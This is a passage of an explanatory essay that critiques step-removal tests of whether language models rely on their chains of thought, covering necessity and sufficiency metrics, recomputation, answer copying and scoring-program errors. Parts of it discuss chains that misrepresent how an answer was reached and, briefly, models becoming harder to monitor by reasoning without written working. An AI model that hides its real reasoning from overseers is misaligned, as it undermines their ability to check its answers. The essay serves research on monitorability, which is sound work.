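# Why language models often need no single reasoning step: redundant pathways or matching from single cues

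## Models that give the same answer whichever step is removed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Most current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. For a school arithmetic problem, the chain may have four sentences: one for the quantities, two for the calculation and one for the total. Models usually get more hard questions right when they write a chain than when they answer straight away, and people can also inspect the text. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system, or an engineer investigating a system's error, would like to treat the chain as a record of how the system reached its answer.

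It is unclear whether a chain of thought records how the model reached its answer. The chain comes before the answer but may not cause it. A model might settle on "negative" from the words of a film review alone, and the sentences in between might have no influence on the verdict. Reading the chain closely does not settle whether they did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each step of a chain raised the chance of a correct answer by having the model finish the problem many times. Other language models then tried to pick out the valuable steps from the text. Capable judges beat a baseline that uses only how common such steps are, but they scored well below the maximum that noise in the estimates would allow.

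To test whether a model relies on its chain of thought, researchers edit the chain, return it to the model and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains off after each sentence, or put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems and less than 10% on easy science questions. On most tasks, their largest model relied on its chain less than a smaller one did.

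### Removing, isolating and shuffling

Cutting a chain short removes everything after the cut, so it cannot isolate the contribution of one sentence. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *The illusion of reasoning*, instead removed one sentence at a time. Their method needs only ordinary paid access to a model, not its internal parameters, and costs one or two dollars per model per task, so they could test commercial systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Since first posting the paper in March 2026, they have changed its title and increased the number of models from 10 to 16. The figures below come from a version with 13 models.

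The procedure starts with a prompt that asks the model to work step by step. A program splits the reply into sentences, discards any shorter than 15 characters, and counts each remaining sentence as a step. The test excludes replies with fewer than two steps. The model then receives a series of new prompts, called probes, each containing an altered version of its own chain of steps. Basu and Chakraborty set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next token, so a different answer should come from the edit rather than chance.

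Write $a$ for the model's original answer and $A(\cdot)$ for the answer it gives when a probe contains the steps in the brackets. For a chain of steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, step necessity is the share of steps whose removal, one at a time, changes the answer:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[A(\text{all steps except } s_i) \neq a\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Step sufficiency is the share of steps that, shown without the other steps, still yield the original answer:

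$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[A(s_i \text{ alone}) = a\right]$$

Shuffle sensitivity is the fraction of times that randomly reordering the steps changes the answer. Basu and Chakraborty try three reorderings per chain. They also remove each of the $n$ steps once and isolate each once, so a chain takes $2n+3$ probes, or 15 if it has six steps.

All three measures compare the new answer with the model's own earlier answer, whether or not that answer was correct, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer can have a necessity of zero. The test removes one step at a time, so if either of two steps can support the answer without the other, it counts both as unnecessary. Only joint removal, which deletes both steps at once, could show that the model needs one of them. In the definition of sufficiency, "alone" means without the other steps but with the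 question still in the prompt.

Basu and Chakraborty expect a reasoning chain to have high necessity and low sufficiency if the model depends on it. They set the thresholds at 30% for necessity and 50% for sufficiency, and call a chain "decorative" when its steps seem not to matter.

### A three-word review

Basu and Chakraborty give the example of a film review that reads, in full, "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five reasoning steps, observing that "slow" emphasises a flaw, that the tone is critical, that extreme slowness is bad and that the writer is dissatisfied. Its verdict was "negative". The verdict stayed the same whichever step the researchers removed (0% necessity), and each step alone was enough to produce it (100% sufficiency).

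MiniMax-M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, wrote nine steps about the same three words and also concluded "negative". Four of the nine steps were necessary (44%), meaning that removing them changed the answer, and six were sufficient (67%). Removing the step about "very, very" amplifying the sentiment flipped the answer to "positive", as did removing the step about the review having no positive modifiers.

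Basu and Chakraborty interpret this as the contrast between decoration and genuine reasoning. But the flips are odd, because after one deletion the probe still contained the review and eight steps, including the observation that "slow" is negative. Nobody who had weighed that evidence would switch to "positive" because one supporting remark was missing. MiniMax-M2.5 also answered "positive" when shown only the step "tone conveys frustration". Its answer clearly depended on the text of its chain, but this looks closer to fragility than to carefully combining evidence. High necessity is therefore a doubtful measure of good reasoning, which affects how much one should infer from low necessity.

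### The main results

Basu and Chakraborty applied the procedure to several standard test sets. SST-2 consists of short extracts from film reviews, which the model has to label positive or negative. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. The results for most models cover about 400 to 500 examples per task.

| Model | Necessity, SST-2 | Sufficiency, SST-2 | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
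|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote about seven steps per review, so the 0.1% of removals that changed its answer on sentiment amounts to a handful in more than three thousand. Removals changed its answers somewhat more often in mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, they changed answers less often in arithmetic than in sentiment, although one would expect each line of arithmetic to depend on the one before. Some of this may come from which chains counted as testable. GPT-5.4 replied to a quarter of the GSM8K problems with only a number, and those replies were excluded, while Claude's mathematical chains averaged only 2.8 sentences.

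The two tasks also have different chance baselines. On a two-way choice, a model that guessed at random on every probe would score about 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. MiniMax-M2.5's sentiment scores, 37.1% for necessity and 60.7% for sufficiency, are not very far from that. A lucky guess is almost impossible in mathematics, so a sufficiency of 80% or 90% there is more striking.

MiniMax-M2.5's necessity score may also be unreliable because of how its replies were scored. When Basu and Chakraborty asked it for only a verdict, with no reasoning chain, it got at most 1% of the SST-2 reviews right, even though they tried three request formats. They concluded that the model cannot judge a review without first reasoning about it. But random guessing would get about half right, so a score near zero more likely means that the scoring program did not recognise the form of the replies. The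 same problem could inflate necessity if an unreadable reply counts as a changed answer. Basu and Chakraborty report a similar error in a topic-classification test, where a faulty answer extractor gave Claude Opus 73% necessity and the corrected one gave 3.5%.

An average can also hide differences between steps in the same chain. An average necessity of 5%, for example, could come from one indispensable step in every twenty. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated each step's causal contribution to the final prediction and found a few influential steps scattered among many with minimal influence.

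### Reasoning models and newer models

The largest exception in the data comes from models trained specifically to reason at length. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-V3.2, also makes a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1 and has trained smaller "distilled" models to imitate R1's output. For two of these, Basu and Chakraborty report a GSM8K necessity of 91% and 93%, with a sufficiency of only 6% and 7%. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses its steps.

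Another removal test gave very different results. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted steps one at a time from the chains of four reasoning models on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Between 0.0% and 8.9% of the steps were critical, depending on the model and the test set. On GSM8K, none of DeepSeek-R1's 698 steps was critical, compared with 11 of 248 (4.4%) for a small distillation of R1.

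Zhai and colleagues tested a smaller distilled model than Basu and Chakraborty did, kept only chains that had reached the correct answer, and cut the text at paragraph breaks and at words such as "so" and "wait", which tends to produce longer steps. These differences seem unlikely to explain the gap between 4% and 91%. A more likely cause is how each study asked for the answer. In their main protocol, Zhai and colleagues close the model's reasoning phase with its own end marker and demand an answer at once. A reasoning model that gets an ordinary prompt may instead start reasoning again, and if it stops without giving a readable answer, measured necessity rises and sufficiency falls. Nobody has shown that this happened. But until someone runs both procedures on the same model, the claim that distillation makes steps necessary is weakly supported. The finding of low necessity in general-purpose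 models does not face the same conflict.

Few step-removal results exist for the models OpenAI and Anthropic have released since March 2026. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* covers eleven models from the two companies, including Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to the version in the table. It used 30 problems and altered the chains by introducing a wrong calculation, reversing an inference, swapping a fact or deleting a step. The chain did not drive the answer in roughly a fifth of the trials. The newest models were scored as faithful to their chains in 67 to 69% of trials and the smallest in 35 to 42%, contrary to the older finding that more capable models rely on their chains less. These rates combine deletions with the other three edits, so they can't be used to calculate step necessity for Opus 4.7.

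A low score for single steps also does not mean that the model can do without the whole chain. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, erased the entire chain of open reasoning models on MATH-500 and on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. On problems this hard, the models need something in the chain, even if hardly any single sentence is indispensable. This result does not carry over to GPT-5.4 labelling film reviews, which is a much easier task.

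### Several good reasons, or one telling word

If GPT-5.4 does reason about the slow film, it may have more than one reason for its answer. "Slow" is a criticism, "very, very" makes it a strong one, and there is no praise to offset it. Removing one of these considerations leaves the others to support the answer. According to the redundant-pathways account, models generally have several sound lines of reasoning that each support the answer, so losing one step does no harm. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it and removing any one changes nothing.

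The account's strongest argument is that steps called "decorative" because the answer survives their removal can still be part of the reasoning. A mathematician who knows two proofs of a theorem still accepts it when someone deletes a line from one of them, even though that line was part of a proof. One would want a careful reasoner's answer to survive the loss of any one sentence rather than flip to "positive" because a remark about modifiers has been removed.

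Long reasoning chains contain repetition. Zhai and colleagues describe a problem about the domain of the function $\log x^2$ on which DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps. The first step already contained enough to get the answer. In the other 85, the model derived it again in different ways, considered which logarithm the question meant, and returned to where it had started. Deleting any one of those 85 steps should make no difference. But repetition is weaker evidence of redundant pathways than it may seem, because the model may not have used the repeated arguments to reach its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through the chains of several families of reasoning models. It often jumped to a stable, high value within one step, well before the chain ended. Deleting a step after that jump will rarely change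 the answer, whether the jump came from a sound argument or a lucky association.

The cue-matching account starts from the isolation probes. On this view, the model maps a single telling feature to an answer without combining steps. For example, "slow", "critical tone" and "dissatisfaction" each map to "negative". A chain that lists five such features contains five triggers, any one of which is enough to produce the answer, so the answer stays the same when one step is removed or only one is shown. The order of the steps should not matter either. This simple assumption covers all three measures and requires little of the model, since one strongly worded phrase is enough to settle most short reviews.

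If the account is right, the chain misleads readers by describing a weighing of word choice, tone and context that never took place. Someone checking the chain for errors would not be checking the process that produced the answer, and a misleading cue could lead to a wrong answer with a plausible explanation.

Basu and Chakraborty raised the redundancy objection to their own work. The ten-model version of their paper has a section on whether decorative reasoning might be robust reasoning, and the thirteen-model version covers the point in two sentences in its limitations. Their reply relies mainly on sufficiency. They argue that a genuine pathway would have to combine at least two observations, so if each observation alone is enough to recover the answer, the model is not combining information across steps along any pathway. They add that shuffling the steps hardly ever changed GPT-5.4's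 sentiment verdicts, though at least some pathways ought to depend on order. They find the whole pattern "more parsimoniously explained by pattern-matching from individual cues".

They do not present this as proof, because a model might compute an answer from its steps and also reach it by an independent shortcut. Removing a step would then leave the answer unchanged even though part of the reasoning was real. They therefore call their estimates of decorative reasoning possible upper bounds, and grant that only an analysis of the model's internals could fully resolve the question.

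Their argument depends heavily on the premise that genuine reasoning needs two observations, which is too strong for sentiment. "The reviewer calls the film very slow" is one observation and a good reason to answer "negative". A sound inference from one premise would give the same results on every probe as a reaction to one cue, so the most lopsided numbers in the table, GPT-5.4's 0.1% and 98.2%, are the least useful for telling the explanations apart.

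The premise is more reasonable in mathematics, since most word problems do need several facts together, but the cue-matching account has its own problem there. No single word in a problem about bus fares points to 18 as "slow" points to "negative", yet the three general-purpose models in the table still produced their original number in 80 to 93% of probes when given one step without the others. The model may be solving the problem again from the question, which the probe leaves in place, or it may be copying a result that the lone sentence already states. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) includes an extra condition in its definition of an important step to exclude the second possibility. A chain consisting only of "The answer is" and the right number would be sufficient, but no model could have reached that number in one step on a hard problem.

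## What the step tests show the model

The rest of the prompt determines whether a model can solve a problem again or copy its answer from the one step shown. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) print their film review prompts in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, the sixteen-model version of their paper. A removal probe starts with "Based on this reasoning" and a request to choose "positive" or "negative". It then gives the full review and the remaining steps, and ends with "Sentiment:" for the model to complete. An isolation probe starts with "Based ONLY on:" and the single step in quotation marks, followed by the full review. The prompts for the other tasks follow the same structure, so an arithmetic probe should contain the whole problem.

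So a model can answer every probe without using any step. For the three-word review, the prompt that isolates "tone is critical" also contains the words "very, very slow". The model is supposed to disregard text on the next line because of the word "ONLY", but the test doesn't check whether it does. GPT-5.4 would probably answer "negative" even if the quoted step had nothing to do with the review.

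There are good reasons to keep the question in the prompt. A line like "16 − 7 = 9" is useless without the problem it belongs to, and a sentiment probe without the review would mostly test something else, whether a verdict follows from the model's own summary. But with the question included, the test needs a control.

### The missing baseline

The natural control is the same prompt with the same wording and settings, but with no steps in it. With $a$ again for the original answer, what a single step adds is

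$$\text{sufficiency} - \Pr\left[A(\text{no steps}) = a\right]$$

Suppose a model's sufficiency is 95%. If the model also returns to its original answer in 95% of the empty probes, the steps added nothing. If it does so in only 10%, single steps account for 85 points. The sufficiency score is the same in both cases, so "this step suffices" has no clear meaning until someone measures the empty-probe baseline.

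Basu and Chakraborty do not report an empty probe. Their closest test is a direct-answer test, in which they asked for only the answer on 100 examples for each of 22 combinations of model and task. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 1 percentage point more accurate on the film reviews than with one, Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 points more accurate, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was 6 points less accurate.

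These figures measure correctness, whereas sufficiency measures agreement with the earlier answer, but the two are close on a two-way choice. If a model labels 95% of reviews correctly with a chain and 95% without, its two sets of answers must agree on at least 90% of the reviews. Sufficiency scores of 91% for Claude and 97% for DeepSeek are therefore roughly what one would expect from prompts with no steps.

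This weakens the sentiment results as evidence for either main account. Both assume that the steps in the probe produced the answer, but the model may not have used any step. It may still be matching a cue, but the cue could be the word "slow" in the review itself.

The step test grew out of *ICE* (2026), an earlier framework by the same two researchers for evaluating explanations. The *ICE* appendix on chains of thought does compare results against a baseline of randomly chosen subsets of steps. That comparison can show whether some steps matter more than others, but not whether the steps add anything beyond the question itself, because the baseline also contains steps.

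*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes the no-reasoning control part of its definition of necessity. A chain counts as necessary only if the model's probability of giving the target answer without it is below 0.01. This cutoff is meant to exclude cases where the model already had an answer and the chain only justified it afterwards.

### Solving the problem again

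When the model can see the question, a third explanation for low necessity and high sufficiency is recomputation, in which the model answers afresh from the question regardless of the steps in the prompt. Such a model will usually reach its original answer whether one step is removed or only one is kept, even if the steps are not redundant and the model does not react to cues in them.

Recomputation can also occur when the original chain was essential. A model may be unable to solve a word problem without writing out the calculation. If a test removes a step, the model writes out the calculation again and reaches the same answer, so the test doesn't show how it used the steps the first time.

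On GSM8K arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 55 percentage points more accurate with a reasoning chain than when answering directly, so its direct accuracy was at most 45%. Yet it returned to its original answer in 93.4% of the probes that contained a single step. Something in those probes accounted for the difference of at least 48 points.

It could be the content of the steps, but then nearly every step would have to be enough. Let $f$ be the share of steps that take the model all the way to its original answer, and suppose that with any other step it does no better than when it answers directly. Then

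$$f + 0.45\,(1-f) = 0.934$$

which gives $f \approx 0.88$. DeepSeek's chains on GSM8K average seven steps, so about six of the seven would need to deliver the answer on their own. That is hard to believe of grade-school word problems. If six people each pay £3 for a bus ticket, the step "there are six passengers" does not contain 18 or get the model much closer to it. The estimate is rough, since the direct-answer figure comes from only 100 problems, but an error of ten points would barely change it.

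A simpler explanation is that the probes let the model write a new solution, while the direct-answer prompts discouraged it from doing so. Basu and Chakraborty state no limit on the length of the probe replies, and they say the probes used the same settings as the original generation, which had allowed a full chain of reasoning. If the code matched that description, DeepSeek could have worked through the problem again before giving a number. The length of its replies to the probes would show whether it did.

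Basu and Chakraborty explain the same numbers differently. They sort their 22 combinations by whether a chain raises accuracy by more than 20 points and whether necessity is above 20%. They call the nine combinations that meet neither criterion "decoration" and the seven that meet both "genuine reasoning". In the other six, which they call "scaffolding", the chain helps but the individual steps don't seem to matter. They conclude that the chain's structure helps in these cases while its content doesn't. DeepSeek on GSM8K is one example. The most extreme is Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, where the chain raises accuracy on GSM8K by 94 points but necessity is about 1%.

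The test doesn't establish this conclusion. Recomputation could also explain why writing a chain gives a large gain while necessity is low, and it doesn't require the content to be arbitrary. The model might depend on every line it writes while solving the problem, then ignore those lines when someone gives them back. To support the claim about content, a test would have to show that the model still answers correctly from interchangeable steps when it cannot write new ones.

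### Free and forced answers

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, ran an experiment that separates using a supplied chain from writing a new one. They collected chains from three open models, then gave each model its own chain back, intact or altered, and asked for the answer in two ways. In the free condition, the model could continue freely for up to 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). In the forced condition, they added the words "Thus, the answer is", so the model had to complete the sentence immediately.

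With the chain intact, the two conditions gave nearly the same results. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems that each model attempted ten times, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% when free and 88.7% when forced. The other test set in the table, GPQA-Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. In the relevant control, Chen and colleagues supplied the question without any reasoning.

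| Accuracy with no reasoning supplied | AIME 2025, free | AIME 2025, forced | GPQA-Diamond, free | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.3% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 47.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 28.3% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.0% | 4.0% | 48.5% | 44.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3% of the competition problems when it could write before answering and none when it could not, so all of its correct answers depended on reasoning it produced after the prompt ended. If an experimenter had added one step from earlier reasoning to the prompt that allowed writing, and the model had answered correctly, the experimenter might easily have credited that step. Chen and colleagues recognized this problem too, and based their main results on forced answers.

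Basu and Chakraborty tested a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on far easier problems, so the 46.3% figure does not estimate how often that model recomputed in their probes. If anything, a model that can solve nearly half of a competition paper from scratch should have little trouble redoing a grade-school problem.

The amount of recomputation also differs a lot between models. Letting GPT-OSS-120B write freely without a supplied chain raised its AIME score only from 4% to 7%, although it scored 91% with its own chain. It seems to do little reasoning in the part of its output where it gives the answer. The same probe can therefore test one model's use of the supplied text and another's ability to redo the reasoning, so comparing their necessity scores is risky.

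A sufficiency score on multiple-choice questions needs a baseline even when the model is forced to answer immediately. On the science questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 47% with no reasoning and no room to write any, while guessing would give 25%. It must have got that score from the question and the options, and a sufficiency score would include those correct answers.

Models can also do more than before without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute measured this ability before recent models were released, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The best earlier model could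 only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. An OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), linked this ability to how well a model predicts text after its initial training and to some changes in architecture.

Few GSM8K problems would take such a student six minutes. For a current model, the empty-probe baseline on GSM8K could be close to 100% even with forced answers, in which case single steps could add little or nothing.

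### Answers that the steps already contain

A fourth explanation is answer copying, in which the model reads off a result that one of the steps already states. Unlike recomputation, which fails when the model has no opportunity to redo the work, copying fails on an empty probe. Copying can also produce low necessity if the chain states its result more than once.

The sentiment prompts make copying likely. Basu and Chakraborty ask the model to think about word choice, tone, context and "overall assessment", and the last is more or less a request for the verdict. In their argument against redundant pathways, they list "the overall assessment is positive" among the single observations from which a model recovers its answer. But that sentence restates the answer rather than giving a cue or a line of reasoning, so the model can get "positive" from it without any inference.

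Their medical examples have the same problem. One question describes a man whose ears start ringing after chemotherapy and asks how the drug responsible works. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps, the last of which is "Therefore the drug acts by cross-linking DNA". Basu and Chakraborty report that each of the five steps was enough to produce the answer D, but the fifth was almost certain to be enough because it restates option D. The other four may have been enough because the question can be answered without any steps, as GPT-OSS-120B did when it replied with only the letter D.

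Long chains can repeat an answer many times. Chen and colleagues print one that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for an AIME problem about number bases. The model first gets 70 by adding 21 and 49. It then checks the two bases, considers negative numbers, checks again and restates the result several times, so the answer appears seven times in all. If someone deletes one of those lines, six copies are left, so the deleted line would score low on necessity whether or not the model followed the algebra.

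To see how much GPT-OSS-120B relies on such statements, Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in its AIME chains and made it answer immediately. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. It was 4.0% with no chain, so most of the benefit came from the rest of the chain. Some of that benefit may reflect a very short calculation, because a chain that still contains "21 + 49 =" leaves only an addition to do.

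The model also did not copy whatever answer was most common. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into the chains three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. So a model that copies can still be selective, perhaps because the surrounding calculations support only the true answer. This makes copying harder to distinguish from using the steps, because picking the right number may require the model to follow some of the calculations around it.

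Nikankin and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, try to remove both issues before they measure anything. They first force each model to answer without reasoning, five times per problem, and keep only the problems it gets wrong at least four times. They then delete what they call shortcut steps, which either state the answer outright or are enough on their own for the model to reach the right answer in at least four of five attempts. Finally, they discard any chain from which the model can no longer answer reliably.

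The filters removed a large share of the data. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, completed 479 chains, and 82 of those problems (17%) were excluded because they didn't need a chain. For a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, 114 of 453 were excluded (25%). Competition problems are much harder than GSM8K, so a similar filter would presumably exclude more of the problems Basu and Chakraborty used.

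Deleting shortcut steps had a still larger effect. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 330 remaining correct chains, 235 (71%) were still enough to produce the answer. For the R1 distillation, only 121 of 291 (42%) were. In more than half of that model's chains, an immediate correct answer depended on at least one sentence that gave the result away. Some of those sentences may also have contained the final calculation, so the 58% failure rate does not measure copying alone. It is still high enough to cast doubt on any sufficiency score that includes such sentences.

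These filters keep only hard problems on which the model needs to reason and can finish without seeing its conclusion, so the results may not apply to easy questions. Selecting problems this way seems reasonable for studying whether steps can carry information, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often people receive reasoning chains that had no effect on the answer.

### Replies that the scoring program misreads

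Everything so far assumes that the scoring program recorded the answers the models gave.

Step tests can give very wrong results if a program records the model's answers incorrectly. In Basu and Chakraborty's topic-classification data, such an error raised Claude's measured necessity from 3.5% to 73%. The test set, AG News, sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Their first program searched each reply for the category names in a fixed order, starting with "world". Claude's long replies often contained phrases such as "real-world implications", so the program recorded "World" for 475 of 497 articles. After they changed the program to look for the category near the end of the reply, measured accuracy rose from 27% to 86%.

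About a quarter of the articles are world news. If the program labelled almost every original reply "World" but read the shorter probe replies correctly, it would have recorded a change whenever the article was about something else, roughly three times in four. The faulty 73% would then be just the share of articles that weren't world news. To their credit, Basu and Chakraborty publish the error as a warning that extraction mistakes can look like findings about reasoning.

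The warning may apply to the model with the highest necessity in the paper. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, changed its sentiment label after 88.3% of step removals and gave its original label only 1.6% of the time when shown a single step. Basu and Chakraborty call this "genuine sequential chain reasoning". But every prompt included the review, and there were only two labels, so o4-mini would have had to choose the opposite of its original label almost every time to score 1.6%.

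It is much more likely that most of the replies contained no label the program could read. This is an inference, since Basu and Chakraborty do not report how many replies were blank or unreadable. One possible cause is a limit on output length. They mention that o4-mini's limit is set through max_completion_tokens, which also counts the hidden reasoning before the visible reply, so a tight limit could leave the reply empty. But the probes supposedly had the same settings as the original generation, which did produce readable chains. An unusual reply format or a failed request would have the same effect on the scores.

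Kimi-K2.5, like MiniMax-M2.5, scored far below chance in the direct-answer test. It got 3% of the film reviews right in the first run and 0% in a follow-up with three differently worded prompts. The chance of guessing wrong on 100 reviews in a row is around 1 in $10^{30}$. All three prompts asked for a one-word reply, so they could all have failed in the same way, though Basu and Chakraborty argue that the format can't be the cause because all three wordings failed. Kimi also recovered its label from 79.5% of single steps. It seems unlikely that adding a remark about tone could take a model from 0% to 80% on reviews that were already in its prompt.

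One of the "scaffolding" results also looks doubtful. On the medical questions, GPT-OSS-120B was 76 points less accurate when asked for only a letter than when asked to answer step by step. Its direct accuracy was therefore 24% or lower, no better than guessing among four options. Yet when Basu and Chakraborty asked it to answer step by step, it replied to 62% of the questions with only a letter. The two requests should have produced similar replies for most of the test set, so the large gap in accuracy is strange.

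There is another way to check for misread replies, which uses only the published scores. Subtracting sufficiency from 100% gives how often the answer changes after the loss of every step but one. If a model uses the steps, that figure should be higher than necessity, which reflects the loss of only one. This holds on the redundant-pathways account, because one step leaves fewer routes to the answer than ten do. It holds on the cue-matching account as well, since a single step may happen to contain a weak or misleading cue. For several models there is almost no difference:

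| Model and task | Average steps | Answer changed, one step removed | Answer changed, all but one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, GSM8K | 5.1 | 10.9% | 11.1% |
| GLM-5, SST-2 | 16.0 | 17.8% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GSM8K | 11.8 | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, SST-2 | 8.2 | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| Grok-4 without reasoning, GSM8K | not reported | 6.5% | 59.9% |

MiniMax-M2.5 changed its arithmetic answers in about 28% of cases when it lost one step out of twelve, and in about 30% when it lost eleven. These similar rates suggest that the missing steps didn't cause the changes, and that a fixed share of replies went wrong whatever the prompt contained. This could be because the program misread those replies, because the model solved the problem again and got a different result, or both.

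The comparison came out differently for xAI's Grok-4 without its reasoning mode. Its answer changed in 6.5% of removals and 59.9% of isolations, so a single step was often not enough even though the prompt included the problem. GPT-5.4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2 fall in between on GSM8K. GPT-5.4's answers, for instance, changed in 8.8% of removals and 19.7% of isolations. For these models, the amount of chain in the prompt seems to make only a small difference.

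The DeepSeek-R1 distillations show high necessity, which conflicts with the removal test by Zhai and colleagues. Each model's two rates are also nearly equal, at 91.3% and 94.3% for one and 92.5% and 93.3% for the other. The comparison is less informative here, because a model that already loses its answer in nine out of ten removals can't do much worse.

If misread replies are common, they also weaken the support that Basu and Chakraborty claim for their categories. No combination had high necessity without a large gain from the chain, and they take this as validation because the chain must help if its steps matter. But a model whose short replies the program can't read will seem to fail without a chain, which inflates the gain, and will seem to change its answer on the probes, which inflates necessity. Both would then rise together for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra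 is in the "genuine" group on GSM8K, with a necessity of 89% and a gain of 43 points. Its accuracy with a chain was also 43%, so it scored about zero without one. Even 43% is very low for a large model on grade-school arithmetic.

Basu and Chakraborty's published correction covers only the AG News program, and the sixteen-model version still presents o4-mini, MiniMax and Kimi as evidence of reasoning that depends on its steps. But the raw replies are available on request, and counting the blank and unreadable ones for each model would settle most of this without new probes.

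## How redundant pathways make each step unnecessary

Step necessity can be zero even when the scoring program reads every reply correctly and the model uses the steps in its prompt. The test removes one step at a time, and the answer may not depend on any single step.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, illustrates this with two poisonings. In the first, Jane and Julie each give Bob half of a lethal dose, so he would have lived if either woman had stayed at home. This is an AND arrangement, where the effect needs every cause. In the second, each woman gives him a full lethal dose, so either dose alone would have killed him. This is an OR arrangement. Most people would say that both women caused Bob's death in both cases, but removing Jane's poison saves him only in the first.

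A chain of thought can contain both AND and OR arrangements. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) describes it as a graph in which each step rests on a minimal set of earlier steps. Together with the question, those steps are enough to derive the new one, but the derivation fails if any of them is missing, so the steps within a set form an AND arrangement. If a conclusion has two such sets, it can be derived from either, so the sets form an OR arrangement.

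### Causes that the removal test misses

Removing a step to see whether the answer changes is a version of the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea from David Hume in 1748 to the philosopher David Lewis in 1973. Mueller argues that researchers who study the insides of neural networks rely on the test without allowing for its weaknesses. The test is rarely wrong when it identifies a cause, but according to Dyrkolbotn it "does not recognise enough causes".

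Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The shattering is overdetermined, so neither rock counts as a cause under the but-for test.

In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it. Billy's rock is a backup that would have broken the bottle if hers had missed, so the but-for test fails to identify Suzy's rock as the cause. Mueller expects a search to find the first cause and overlook the backup. That can happen in a neural network if the backup only partly compensates for the loss of the first cause, but not if the outcome is all-or-nothing, such as whether the bottle breaks or an answer changes.

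A model might likewise take its answer from one calculation and use a second only when the first is incomplete. The backup can also be recomputation, which needs nothing from the chain. In both cases, the steps that produced the answer have a necessity of zero.

Basu and Chakraborty prove a theorem that equates a step's necessity with its average causal effect. But they define that effect as the difference made by removing the step while the other steps stay in place, which is the but-for test again. The theorem also assumes that the model doesn't compensate for the missing step, and they acknowledge that the estimate is biased if it does.

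Legal theorists use the NESS test, which works better for the case of two full doses. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Jane's full dose passes because it forms a sufficient set by itself. The test would also suit chains of thought, but it requires experiments on sets of steps, and a seven-step chain has 128 subsets.

Theorists still disagree about who caused Bob's death when Jane gives him half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full one. Under the NESS test, only Julie killed him. Dyrkolbotn thinks Jane contributed too, and proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only when there is independent evidence that it was. By that standard, getting the same answer without a reasoning step isn't enough to show that the step played no part when it was there.

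### Two solutions to one problem

A GSM8K problem about a woman who keeps ducks shows how far this can move the score. Her ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. One solution counts the eggs she sells:

1. 16 − 3 − 4 = 9
2. 9 × 2 = 18

Another starts with the value of all the eggs and subtracts the value of the seven she keeps:

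3. 16 × 2 = 32
4. 7 × 2 = 14
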